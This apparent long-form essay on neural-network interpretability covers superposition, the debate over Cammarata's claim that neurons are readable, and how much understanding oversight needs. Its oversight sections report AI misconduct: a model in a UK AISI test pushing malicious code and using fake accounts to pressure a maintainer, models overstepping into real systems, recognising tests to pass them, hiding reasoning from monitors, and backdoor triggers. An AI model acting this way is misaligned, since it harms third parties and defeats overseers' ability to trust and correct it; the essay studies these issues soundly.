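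One of his examples is a bank's network that uses 100 facts about a loan applicant. A list of all 100 facts and all the weights would be useless to the applicant, while an explanation that mentions only the two most important facts would be inaccurate. Many existing explanations have this problem, but a short and accurate one may still be possible. The network might combine the 100 facts into a few quantities, such as income minus debts, that a person could easily follow.

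Yampolskiy's main mathematical argument treats an explanation as a compressed version of the model that keeps everything relevant. Since some data can't be compressed, he concludes that some decisions can't be explained. Mathematicians have proved that incompressible data exist, but Yampolskiy only assumes that some of an advanced AI's decisions are incompressible. Nearly all long strings are random noise, whereas trained networks have a good deal of structure. He adds that an AI system could limit itself to decisions it can explain, but would then make worse ones. This assumes that the best decision is sometimes unexplainable, which is what he set out to prove.

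Yampolskiy also argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent system of axioms for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, provided a program can list the axioms. He matches decisions with mathematical statements and explanations with proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. The matching is an assumption, and he notes that it may not preserve the meaning of the decisions. It also doesn't fit the question of why a program gave a certain answer. The program reached its answer in a finite number of steps, and a record of those steps proves that it gives that answer, though the record may be far too long to read. Gödel's theorem might be relevant if we wanted a proof that the decision was right.

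He also argues that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so it can't fully understand a mind with many more. This assumes that a person needs a separate mental state for each state of the thing they understand, but schoolchildren understand addition even though there are infinitely many possible sums. He also predicts that nobody could grasp a concept that requires an IQ above 250, since no one has ever scored so high. He offers no proof. IQ tests rank people against each other, so it isn't clear what it would mean for a concept to require a score that nobody has.

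Yampolskiy concludes that a non-trivial explanation can't be both accurate and understandable, but one of his own examples contradicts this. A chess program could explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. That explanation is completely accurate, and a good player could follow it. His weaker claim, that some decisions of some systems have no readable and fully accurate explanation, may well be true. Suzuki and Wang's theorem supports it better, because they define complexity and faithfulness exactly and prove how these limit the length of an explanation.

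### The cost of finding an explanation

A short explanation could exist and still be very hard to find. Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, the part of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) states that many hoped-for uses of neural networks depend on this search. The search is based on what the paper calls the circuit hypothesis, the idea that networks might carry out their abilities through small circuits.

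The obvious way to find the smallest circuit is to try every combination of neurons. Even the modular addition network, with 512 neurons, has about 10^154 combinations, far more than any computer could test. A more efficient method might avoid testing most of them, so computer scientists have studied how well any method could do.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) examines simpler questions about a network's decisions, such as what is the smallest change to a loan application that would reverse the result. For networks with several layers, this question is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take impractically long on large, difficult cases. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) prove that understanding circuits would remain hard even if researchers had overcome many other obstacles,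 and that accepting an approximate answer doesn't avoid the problem.

These limits come from the amount of computation required, so they would apply to an AI system searching for circuits as well as to a person. But such proofs generally concern methods that must work on every possible network, including the hardest ones. Nanda and colleagues didn't have to test 10^154 combinations, because they noticed regular waves in the network's activity and used their knowledge of Fourier analysis to decide where to look next. Training may often leave regularities like these, which would make real networks easier to search than the worst cases.

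Researchers can also use faster methods that don't guarantee the best answer. Adolfi and colleagues list faithfulness and the ability to handle large networks among the challenges for circuit discovery, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated searches with provable guarantees. A person who receives a proposed circuit can test it without repeating the search, by predicting what will happen when they change or remove parts of it and checking those predictions on as many inputs as they have time for.

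## How much of current language models researchers can read

Language models would be much easier to explain if every neuron had one recognisable job. Researchers could label the neurons and work out how they act together. For years most of the field thought this approach was hopeless, because each neuron people looked at seemed to have several unrelated jobs. But in the autumn of 2026, researchers at two AI companies published evidence that most neurons are readable. Critics replied that this still explains very little of what the models do.

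### Why networks seemed tangled

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. A well-known example, in an image model, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, so nobody could tell from its activity alone which of the two a picture showed. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, describe polysemanticity as a key barrier to interpreting large language models.

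The leading explanation was superposition. A network may need to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it might spread each concept over several neurons and use each neuron for several concepts. This works as long as only a few of the concepts are present at once.

For example, suppose a network has only two numbers to record three concepts. It could use the pair (1, 0) for a cat, (−0.5, 0.87) for a car and (−0.5, −0.87) for a violin, three points spaced evenly around a circle. To check for a cat, a later neuron multiplies each number by the matching number in the cat's pair and adds up the products. If there is a cat, it gets 1. If there is a car or a violin, it gets −0.5, which the usual adjustment turns into zero. So two numbers are enough to tell three concepts apart, but the first number changes for all of them and looks polysemantic. Because the concepts share numbers, they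 can also interfere with each other. If a cat and a car appear together, their pairs add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the check for each gives only 0.5 instead of 1.

Superposition is only one possible cause of the polysemanticity that researchers observe. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three others. For instance, a network could use the activations of two neurons to represent a cat as (0.7, 0.7) and a car as (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but this isn't superposition, because there are no more concepts than neurons and the concepts don't interfere with each other.

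Superposition would make individual neurons hard to interpret, because the concepts that share a neuron would be grouped arbitrarily. A network could combine cats with cars, or equally well with violins, as long as the two rarely appeared together. If the combined concepts had nothing in common, no amount of background would help a person find a connection between them.

### Undoing the tangle with a second network

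Researchers tried to get around superposition by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activity of the first. The autoencoder turns the activity of a layer into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original activity from that list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises lists with too many numbers above zero. In the example above, a successful autoencoder would turn the pair (0.5, 0.87) into "cat 1, car 1, violin 0". People can then look at what each number in the list responds to and try to name it.

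In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. Anthropic's researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale that went up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater couldn't think of any hypothesis about it. An automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

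But sparse autoencoders reproduce a model's activity imperfectly. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that when researchers replace the activity at one point in a language model with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's predictions usually become about as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a whole circuit this way would require inserting several autoencoders, which could make the predictions even worse. Chris Potts of Stanford University notes in *Methodological disaster zone* that sparse autoencoders also do worse than simple baselines on the AxBench benchmark.

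Some researchers have gone back to studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as an autoencoder's features do. They then traced circuits through the neurons without training a second network.

### The case that networks are already clean

In an essay published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, now at the AI company Goodfire, rejects superposition as the explanation for the tangle. Cammarata helped produce the evidence for superposition and argues that the field misread it.

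According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. If so, the neuron responds to a single feature, which people overlooked because they were thinking in terms of whole objects.

Another piece of evidence came from a circuit that Cammarata and the interpretability researcher Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a signal for cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car signal among the dog neurons for later neurons to recover. But Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, so nothing was stored there. He knows of no other published circuit with the pattern that superposition would require.

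Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the image model in which these examples appeared. In the original version, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. He changed the architecture in ways that engineers have since adopted to help deep networks learn, but kept the same size and training pictures. In the new version, 99 to 100 per cent of those neurons are easy to interpret. He calls it "the first non-trivial neural network I feel I mostly understand".

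If networks use superposition when they run out of neurons, smaller networks should have more neurons that combine unrelated concepts. Cammarata tested this by training versions of the model across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had coarser concepts rather than combinations of unrelated ones. For example, they had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had a separate neuron for each kind. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, also mentions the essay's findings that layers with very few neurons stayed interpretable and that sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons.

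These experiments are good evidence about one family of image models, because Cammarata changed one thing at a time and superposition predicted a different result. Other old image networks may be harder to read. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, a network from 2012, certain combinations of neurons give more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons. AlexNet's architecture is also out of date, so the same improvements might make it readable, but we can't assume they would.

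### How a neuron gets several related jobs

Many neurons in language models still respond to more than one thing. Cammarata thinks most of them got that way through what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron repeatedly extends what it already responds to. One neuron responded at first to the letters "iy", later to "diy" as well, and eventually also to the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic.

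Such a story is easy to make up afterwards, because a clever person can connect almost any two things. Cats and cars, for instance, both have two shiny round things on the front, eyes and headlights. Watching a neuron during training is a better check, because it shows which responses came first and whether later ones grew out of them. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 design and followed the least legible neurons he could find. He found that they were spreading into neighbouring concepts rather than random ones.

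Recursive generalization also changes what background a reader needs. If there are reasons for the groupings, a person with the right background can discover those reasons. The neuron in the example is understandable to a reader who knows what DIY stands for, but not to one who doesn't speak English.

### What 90 per cent refers to

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He found similar results in models with up to trillions of weights.

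A pole is one of the two directions, positive or negative, in which a neuron can be active. The simple neuron described at the start turns every negative sum into zero, so it has only one pole. In many recent language models, each neuron computes two sums from the same input. It adjusts one of them, called the gate, so that negative values become nearly zero, and then multiplies the result by the other sum. If the gate's sum is 3 and the other is −2, the neuron's activity is about −5.7. If both are negative, its activity is close to zero. A neuron can therefore be strongly positive for one kind of text and strongly negative for another, and Cammarata counts these as separate poles with separate jobs. This is reasonable because the two signs have opposite effects on the rest of the model, but it means a neuron with two unrelated jobs can count as two clean poles.

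The percentage also depends on how much weak activity a researcher includes. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic, and more weakly to stories about other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. It appears to respond to one subject if a researcher counts only its strong responses, and to several related subjects if the weak ones are included. Cammarata's tools also sometimes counted too many jobs for a neuron. They classified the Titanic neuron as having unrelated jobs because they used only the words before each response, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word was "boat".

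Cammarata calls these audits preliminary and says that nobody should take the number as precise. He cut it from a draft, then restored it because early readers felt lost without a number. Only part of the difference between the 2023 figure of 1.7 per cent readable and the 2026 figure of 90 per cent reflects progress in understanding, because the models, the tools and the standard for "readable" all changed in between.

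### Testing the descriptions

A label can sound right and still be wrong, so a better test is whether people can use it to predict something. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 10 November 2026) uses this kind of test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model has many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

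They first tested how many active neurons matter. For each token, they kept only the strongest 7.8 per cent of the activity in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9 per cent. This supports Cammarata's decision to concentrate on strong responses, because the weak ones contribute little to the model's predictions.

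Tigges and colleagues then studied what each neuron does by tracing which earlier parts of the model drive it and which later parts use its output. This avoids a mistake that Jonas and Kording demonstrated on the MOS 6502 chip, where the activity of some transistors tracked the screen's brightness even though they weren't directly involved in controlling it. Tigges and colleagues grouped each neuron's uses into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that was far more important than the others. For example, one neuron's main mode was for Colorado, but it also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

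AI agents described the neurons. An agent could run experiments on a neuron and revise its hypothesis before writing a short description in plain English. Tigges and colleagues then tested the descriptions in three ways.

1. They gave a description to another AI model, the judge, and asked it whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
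2. They asked for a prediction of the neuron's activity at each token in passages where it fires strongly. They removed the neuron's real activity from the model and put the predicted values in its place. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired.
3. They used the descriptions to write new text that would activate the neuron. This text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

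The 95 per cent comes from an easy comparison with random text. A description as vague as "places in the western United States" would be enough to tell a passage about Colorado from one about cooking. The 73 per cent comes from a stricter and more useful test, since the prediction has to be right about each token and has to work in place of the neuron inside the model. It also shows how much the descriptions leave out. More than a quarter of the repairable damage remains for a single neuron, and a language model has a great many neurons. By contrast, when Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 neurons in the modular addition network with short formulas, all at once, its answers stayed just as accurate.

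The new text is the best evidence of the three. Anyone can find a pattern in examples they have already seen, but these descriptions led to new examples stronger than any in the data.

### Reading concepts from the middle of a model

All of this mainly describes when a neuron fires. To help study its effect on the model, researchers have built tools called lenses. *The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) describes a lens as roughly anything that turns a model's activity into something a person can partly interpret, usually a list of likely tokens. For example, while a model works on the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a good lens might show the word "Texas" in one of the middle layers.

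Anthropic's researchers introduced one of these tools, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in July 2026. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation would change if each input changed slightly. To make the lens for a middle layer, the researchers calculate how small changes in that layer's numbers would affect the numbers at the end of the model, then average the results over many positions in many texts. Multiplying the layer's numbers by the averaged table roughly translates them into the words they make the model more likely to produce.

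In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used the lens to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, including reasoning steps that never appear in its output. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, independently repeated some of the findings on another model and described this work in a collection of commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues.

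The J-lens has two limits. The first is that it relies on an average, which can be misleading. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in the text contribute mostly noise. Their improved version sorts the activity into clusters, makes a separate table for each, and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings. The second limit, which is harder to remove, is that the lens reads only the concepts a model can put into words. Gurnee and colleagues say these are a small set on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing, so a person who relies on the lens may miss most of what the model does.

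Researchers can also get descriptions of a model's internal activity in whole sentences instead of single words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to write a description of a pattern of activity, and another copy to rebuild the activity from that description. Both copies were rewarded according to how accurately the activity was rebuilt. The descriptions became more informative over training, and during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release they revealed cases where the model had recognised a test without saying so. But the training didn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods.

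### What neurons add to the output

On 23 November, two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, published a study of neurons from outside Goodfire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined three reasons why the field had given up on neurons:

- One neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs.
- Models seem to represent the same concept differently from layer to layer.
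- Facts seem to be spread over many neurons.

When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activity, to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that the model keeps for each position in the text. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to translate these fixed lists into words. They then tested the interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

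One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" for both a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and one about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by the questions it fires for, because their topics are unrelated. An earlier automated description, based on when the neuron fires, doesn't mention "John".

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This agrees well with Cammarata's view, although his figure is a share of poles and theirs is a share of sampled cases. Their method only covers contributions that a lens can translate into words, and somebody has to decide which words count as related.

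Their other results were more mixed. A neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which should make it easier to trace a concept through a model. Facts are spread across neurons, so researchers usually have to change many of them before a model gets a fact wrong. But these neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so a person could read each one and see why it is involved, though they would have to read many to explain one answer.

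### How many neurons one token needs

The number of neurons in an explanation matters as much as whether each has a label. Using the same limit as Tigges and colleagues, a 2.9 per cent rise in loss, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model has to keep for each token. The test covered 23 open models, and larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

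| Model family | Sizes compared (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These figures also imply that the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. A person who read one description every five seconds, day and night, would finish them all in about 11 weeks. Reading the model's 27 billion weights at one a second would take more than 850 years, so labelling neurons greatly shortens the task. But the same person would need more than two weeks to read the descriptions of the neurons behind a single token, and would then have to work out how those neurons combined. Many of them probably handle routine work such as grammar, and explaining one interesting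 choice might require far fewer.

The same tests suggest that neurons in mixture-of-experts models may be less selective than they look. In two such models, the experts' neurons seemed very selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. When the researchers grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from grouping the tokens. The researchers haven't yet checked whether this holds in the model that Goodfire tested, and it may not.

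### The critics and Cammarata's replies

The essay drew attention well outside the field. Landymore's *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI praised it and that a prominent OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had been discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire therefore has much to gain if the essay is right, which makes the results from outside the company more valuable.

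Other researchers were much less impressed. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Potts said the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports his complaint that the work uses the word "readable" too loosely.

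Potts's description was fairer in October than it is now. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and the evidence for it then came mostly from his own audits. The two November studies tested parts of it, and both support the claim that most neurons have few jobs. They do less to answer Potts's other point, because knowing each neuron's job does not by itself explain how neurons work together.

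Cammarata replied that some people have taken his claims too far. *Media Monitor* reports his view that the news is good but not a full solution, and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter. This uncertainty matters because a combination can represent something that no single neuron in it does. Language models also have attention layers, and describing a neuron doesn't explain how those layers brought it the information it responds to.

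Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about neurons but expects something like superposition in the residual stream. Every layer has to pass its results through that one list of numbers, so they need to be compressed much more. Linsefors also thinks that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference for a network to work well. If she is right, researchers can read the neurons one by one but will still have trouble reading the residual stream.

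### How 90 per cent and 0.01 per cent can both be right

Cammarata and Hilton give figures for different things. Cammarata's is the share of poles whose main job a person can describe. Hilton's, 0.01 per cent, is for how much of the model's workings people understand, including how the parts produce its behaviour. There is no agreed unit for that, so Hilton's figure is better read as "almost nothing" than as a measurement.

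Olah has compared a network's weights to a compiled computer program, and a neuron to one of the program's variables. Someone who has identified every variable in a shop's program, say the price, the tax and the discount, still doesn't know whether the program subtracts the discount before or after it calculates the tax. They also need the instructions that connect the variables, which in a neural network are in the weights.

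A description also leaves out most of what the weights specify about a single neuron. Suppose the residual stream has 5,000 numbers. A neuron of the kind described above then needs 5,000 weights for each of its two sums and 5,000 for its output, or 15,000 in all. Even at 4 bits each, those weights take up 60,000 bits, while a 20-word description contains at most about 840, or 1.4 per cent as many. Much of the missing information may be unimportant, but some of it matters, since the descriptions couldn't repair all of the damage.

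A person could correctly name nine tenths of a language model's parts and still explain very little of what the model does. But naming the parts is a necessary start. Nobody could learn how the MOS 6502 processor carries out a program without first learning which parts are the adder and the registers. Until recently, researchers lacked even this basic knowledge of the parts of language models.

### What people can now predict

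The practical test of understanding is whether someone can predict the result of a change nobody has tried, and say why. The new descriptions of single neurons do fairly well on this test. They can be used to predict how neurons respond to unfamiliar text, and they were good enough to produce text that activated neurons more strongly than any known example. An AI model made the predictions in the Goodfire study, but a person could probably use many of the descriptions in the same way, since they are in plain English.

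Predicting what the whole model will do is much harder than predicting the effect of one neuron. Someone who knows about the "John" neuron can predict that switching it off will make "John" less likely in answers about both the password cracker and the Gospel, and can explain why, which someone with only the older description of the neuron couldn't do. But neither could predict whether the model would still answer correctly without knowing which other neurons contribute to the same facts, and how strongly.

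In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also tried using neurons for practical work, which is closer to a test of whole behaviours. They report that selected neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search does. Classifiers trained on labelled examples usually do better still, and a person can train one without understanding anything about the model.

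Their work on hidden behaviours is more encouraging. They compared a model's neurons before and after further training gave it an undesirable behaviour, such as a response to a secret trigger, and the comparison helped an auditor find what had changed. They also looked at models that developers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining the neurons helped to show how. Someone who had only watched such a model fail to answer might have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

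These successes concern particular behaviours, and Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved away from its earlier aim of fully understanding models. To test how far neuron descriptions could take people towards that aim, researchers could give the descriptions to one group of volunteers and let another group only use the model. Both groups would then predict how the model would answer new prompts after researchers disabled several neurons at once. If the group with the descriptions did no better, then even accurate descriptions would have given them little understanding of the model.

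## How much understanding oversight requires

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before pharmacologists discovered how it relieves pain. They knew from experience that it worked and roughly what dose was safe, but not which other drugs would work the same way. People who oversee AI systems watch for problems and correct or stop a system when necessary. They may not need to understand the whole mechanism either, and how much they need to understand depends on what they are trying to do.

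### Finding the cause of an incident

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations.

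The worst case was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides harmful code in software that other people will install. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt did no harm, but AISI and Anthropic investigated why the model tried it.

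The model attacked the maintainer just as often when AISI replayed the scenario and told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. When AISI asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. Unless the model disbelieved what AISI told it, the attacks weren't caused by a lack of information, such as not knowing that the maintainer was real.

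Schliesser worried that language models have no usable flight recorder. But unlike plane crash investigators, people investigating an AI incident can rerun it with one thing changed to learn what would have made a difference, even if they can't read the model's weights.

In the replays, newer Claude models attacked less but stated more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks. If awareness explains it, the newer models may be no safer in real use.

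The replays also didn't reveal where the behaviour came from. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames poor operational security and two faults in its models, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The second fault is close to a description of what happened. Knowing about it lets us predict similar trouble on other tasks, but not identify what in training produced it. Anthropic accepts that lasting progress also depends on understanding how such faults arise.

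So partial understanding was enough to weaken one explanation and prevent a simple repeat, because AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests. Correcting the model itself requires knowing more about the cause.

### Predicting failures

To predict a failure, a person has to know what conditions produce it and recognise them in a new situation. Partial understanding may be enough for a failure that people have already seen. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, Google DeepMind interpretability team, 2025) gives an example. If a model's refusals of harmful requests all depend on one pattern of activity, anyone who can remove that pattern should be able to make the model comply. A developer who knows this can foresee that someone might do so once the weights are public, without knowing how the model does anything else.

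Predicting a failure nobody has seen is much harder. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) describes this as one of the original hopes for interpretability, even for models that nobody had built yet. But knowing about the refusal pattern doesn't help predict a failure unrelated to refusals. The person would need to understand the mechanism well enough to work out what else it could do, just as someone who understands the adder in the MOS 6502 can predict faults in programs they have never run.

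### Detecting deception

A person who wants to detect deception has to compare what a model writes with the information and aims behind it. For some models, reading the chain of thought has been an easy way to do this, but it can't reveal plans the model doesn't write down, and it is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

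Researchers can sometimes get around this by looking inside the model. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour and measured a misalignment rate of 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's team therefore tried to suppress the model's ability to recognise tests.

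The researchers used a steering vector, a list of numbers added to or subtracted from a model's activity to change its behaviour. Suppose the activity is (3, 1) on a prompt that looks like a test and (1, 1) on one that doesn't. The difference, (2, 0), roughly represents "this is a test", and subtracting it while the model runs should weaken that signal. The team's best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and with it the model misbehaved in roughly 8 per cent of tests.

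DeepMind's team uses this case to argue that partial understanding can be enough. The researchers knew very little about what was happening inside the model, but they still learned that the 0 per cent was misleading. They couldn't be sure that 8 per cent was the true rate, because the vector suppressed only part of the model's test awareness and could have had side effects. A similar experiment on the newer Claude models could help settle the dispute between Anthropic and AISI. If attacks became more frequent when researchers suppressed test awareness, better training couldn't be the whole explanation.

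Partial understanding is more useful for finding deception than for ruling it out. DeepMind's team imagines a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss every strategic lie. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that in a January 2026 test, the company's pre-release audits caught a model trained to sabotage it. But this model's sabotage was overt, and a model that hid its intentions would be harder to catch.

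### Certifying that a system is safe

Whoever certifies a system has to be confident that it won't fail seriously in any situation it is likely to meet. Tests alone can justify only limited confidence. If a model does no harm in 300,000 independent test runs, we can be 95 per cent confident that it does harm in fewer than 1 in 100,000 runs. A model run 100 million times a day could still do harm up to 1,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which wasn't true of Sonnet 4.5.

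Understanding the mechanism could justify more confidence, but partial understanding probably won't be enough, because a person who understood nine tenths of a model could still miss a danger in the rest. In the interview *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda doubts that researchers will ever understand enough to give "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want". Wiblin warns in the introduction that nobody can tell which models, if any, we should trust to operate military equipment on their own.

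People can also make a system safer by controlling its surroundings. AISI now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. People then need to understand much less about the model and more about the environment, which is easier to understand because people designed it. But people make mistakes when they design environments. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the environment. Containment is also less useful for a model whose job requires access to the outside world.

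### Why two laboratories changed their aims

In December 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and was working on specific safety problems instead. The team was disappointed with progress towards the old aim. Newer models had also begun to show behaviour worth studying for its own sake, including signs of scheming and of recognising when they were being tested.

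The team lists several obstacles to full understanding, including superposition and self-repair. In self-repair, other parts of a model compensate when researchers disable one part, so the disabled part looks less important than it was. Models also increasingly work over many steps, using tools and reading the results, which is much more complicated than making a single prediction.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders also shaped its decision. It spent much of 2024 on them, and at first measured progress by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activity. The scores improved, but nobody knew how much understanding a given score represented. The team learned more from practical tasks. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on autoencoders, such as harmful-text detectors, would work better on unfamiliar material, but this turned out to be mostly false.

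DeepMind's team now recommends that every project include a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the project's real aim. A proxy task can test how well people understand a model. In one, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal tried to discover it.

Lindsey's update of 3 December 2026 describes a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that is likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey emphasises urgent needs rather than the slow progress that DeepMind's team had emphasised. Developers need other ways to monitor models as they do more reasoning without writing it down. They also need to explain real incidents, which often requires knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

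These are good reasons for the teams to change what they work on, but they don't show that full understanding is impossible. DeepMind's team says so too, and calls reverse engineering one of several bets.

### The case for still seeking full understanding

In the comments on the DeepMind post, one reader argues that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that their uses are almost impossible to foresee. Newton and Darwin could hardly have explained in advance how their theories would change the world, let alone limited themselves to work that would produce useful results within ten years. Another reader replies that the great majority of progress comes from small improvements, and that people can greatly reduce the risks of AI without understanding intelligence from first principles.

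The examples of Newton and Darwin are a bit selective, because few people remember curious researchers who found nothing. A stronger objection, made in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, is that if interpretability has to compete with simpler methods on practical tasks, the work that survives will be whatever scored well rather than whatever produced understanding. The steering vector for Sonnet 4.5 is a good example, since it was very useful but explained little.

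*Balancing Rigor and Utility* adds that DeepMind's team doesn't explain how a researcher would notice that progress on a proxy task no longer meant progress toward the real goal. Deeper understanding would help here, because a researcher who knew why a lie detector worked, and not just how well it scored, could say what kind of model would defeat it without waiting for it to fail.

The evidence has also changed since DeepMind's team listed the obstacles. If Cammarata is right that most neurons are readable, superposition is a smaller obstacle than the team thought. Self-repair and models that work over many steps would remain obstacles. Still, some researchers have good reason to keep pursuing the kind of understanding that the two laboratories no longer put first, particularly since certification may require it.

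### Whether the chance is slipping away

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, argued in *Science* in June 2026 that the chance to keep AI intelligible is narrowing. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up* summarises their argument. They want people to keep enough insight into AI to oversee it meaningfully and catch risks before these become too deeply embedded to undo, but they don't think this requires understanding every parameter.

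Horvitz and West see several ways in which people could lose that insight:

- AI systems increasingly design and improve other AI systems. People may see that the results are better without knowing why.
- AI agents that communicate with each other could drift away from human language and ways of reasoning.
- Systems that work with people for a long time may learn their preferences, fears and need to belong, while people understand the systems less and less.
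- Models that recognise a test may give the answers that testers expect.
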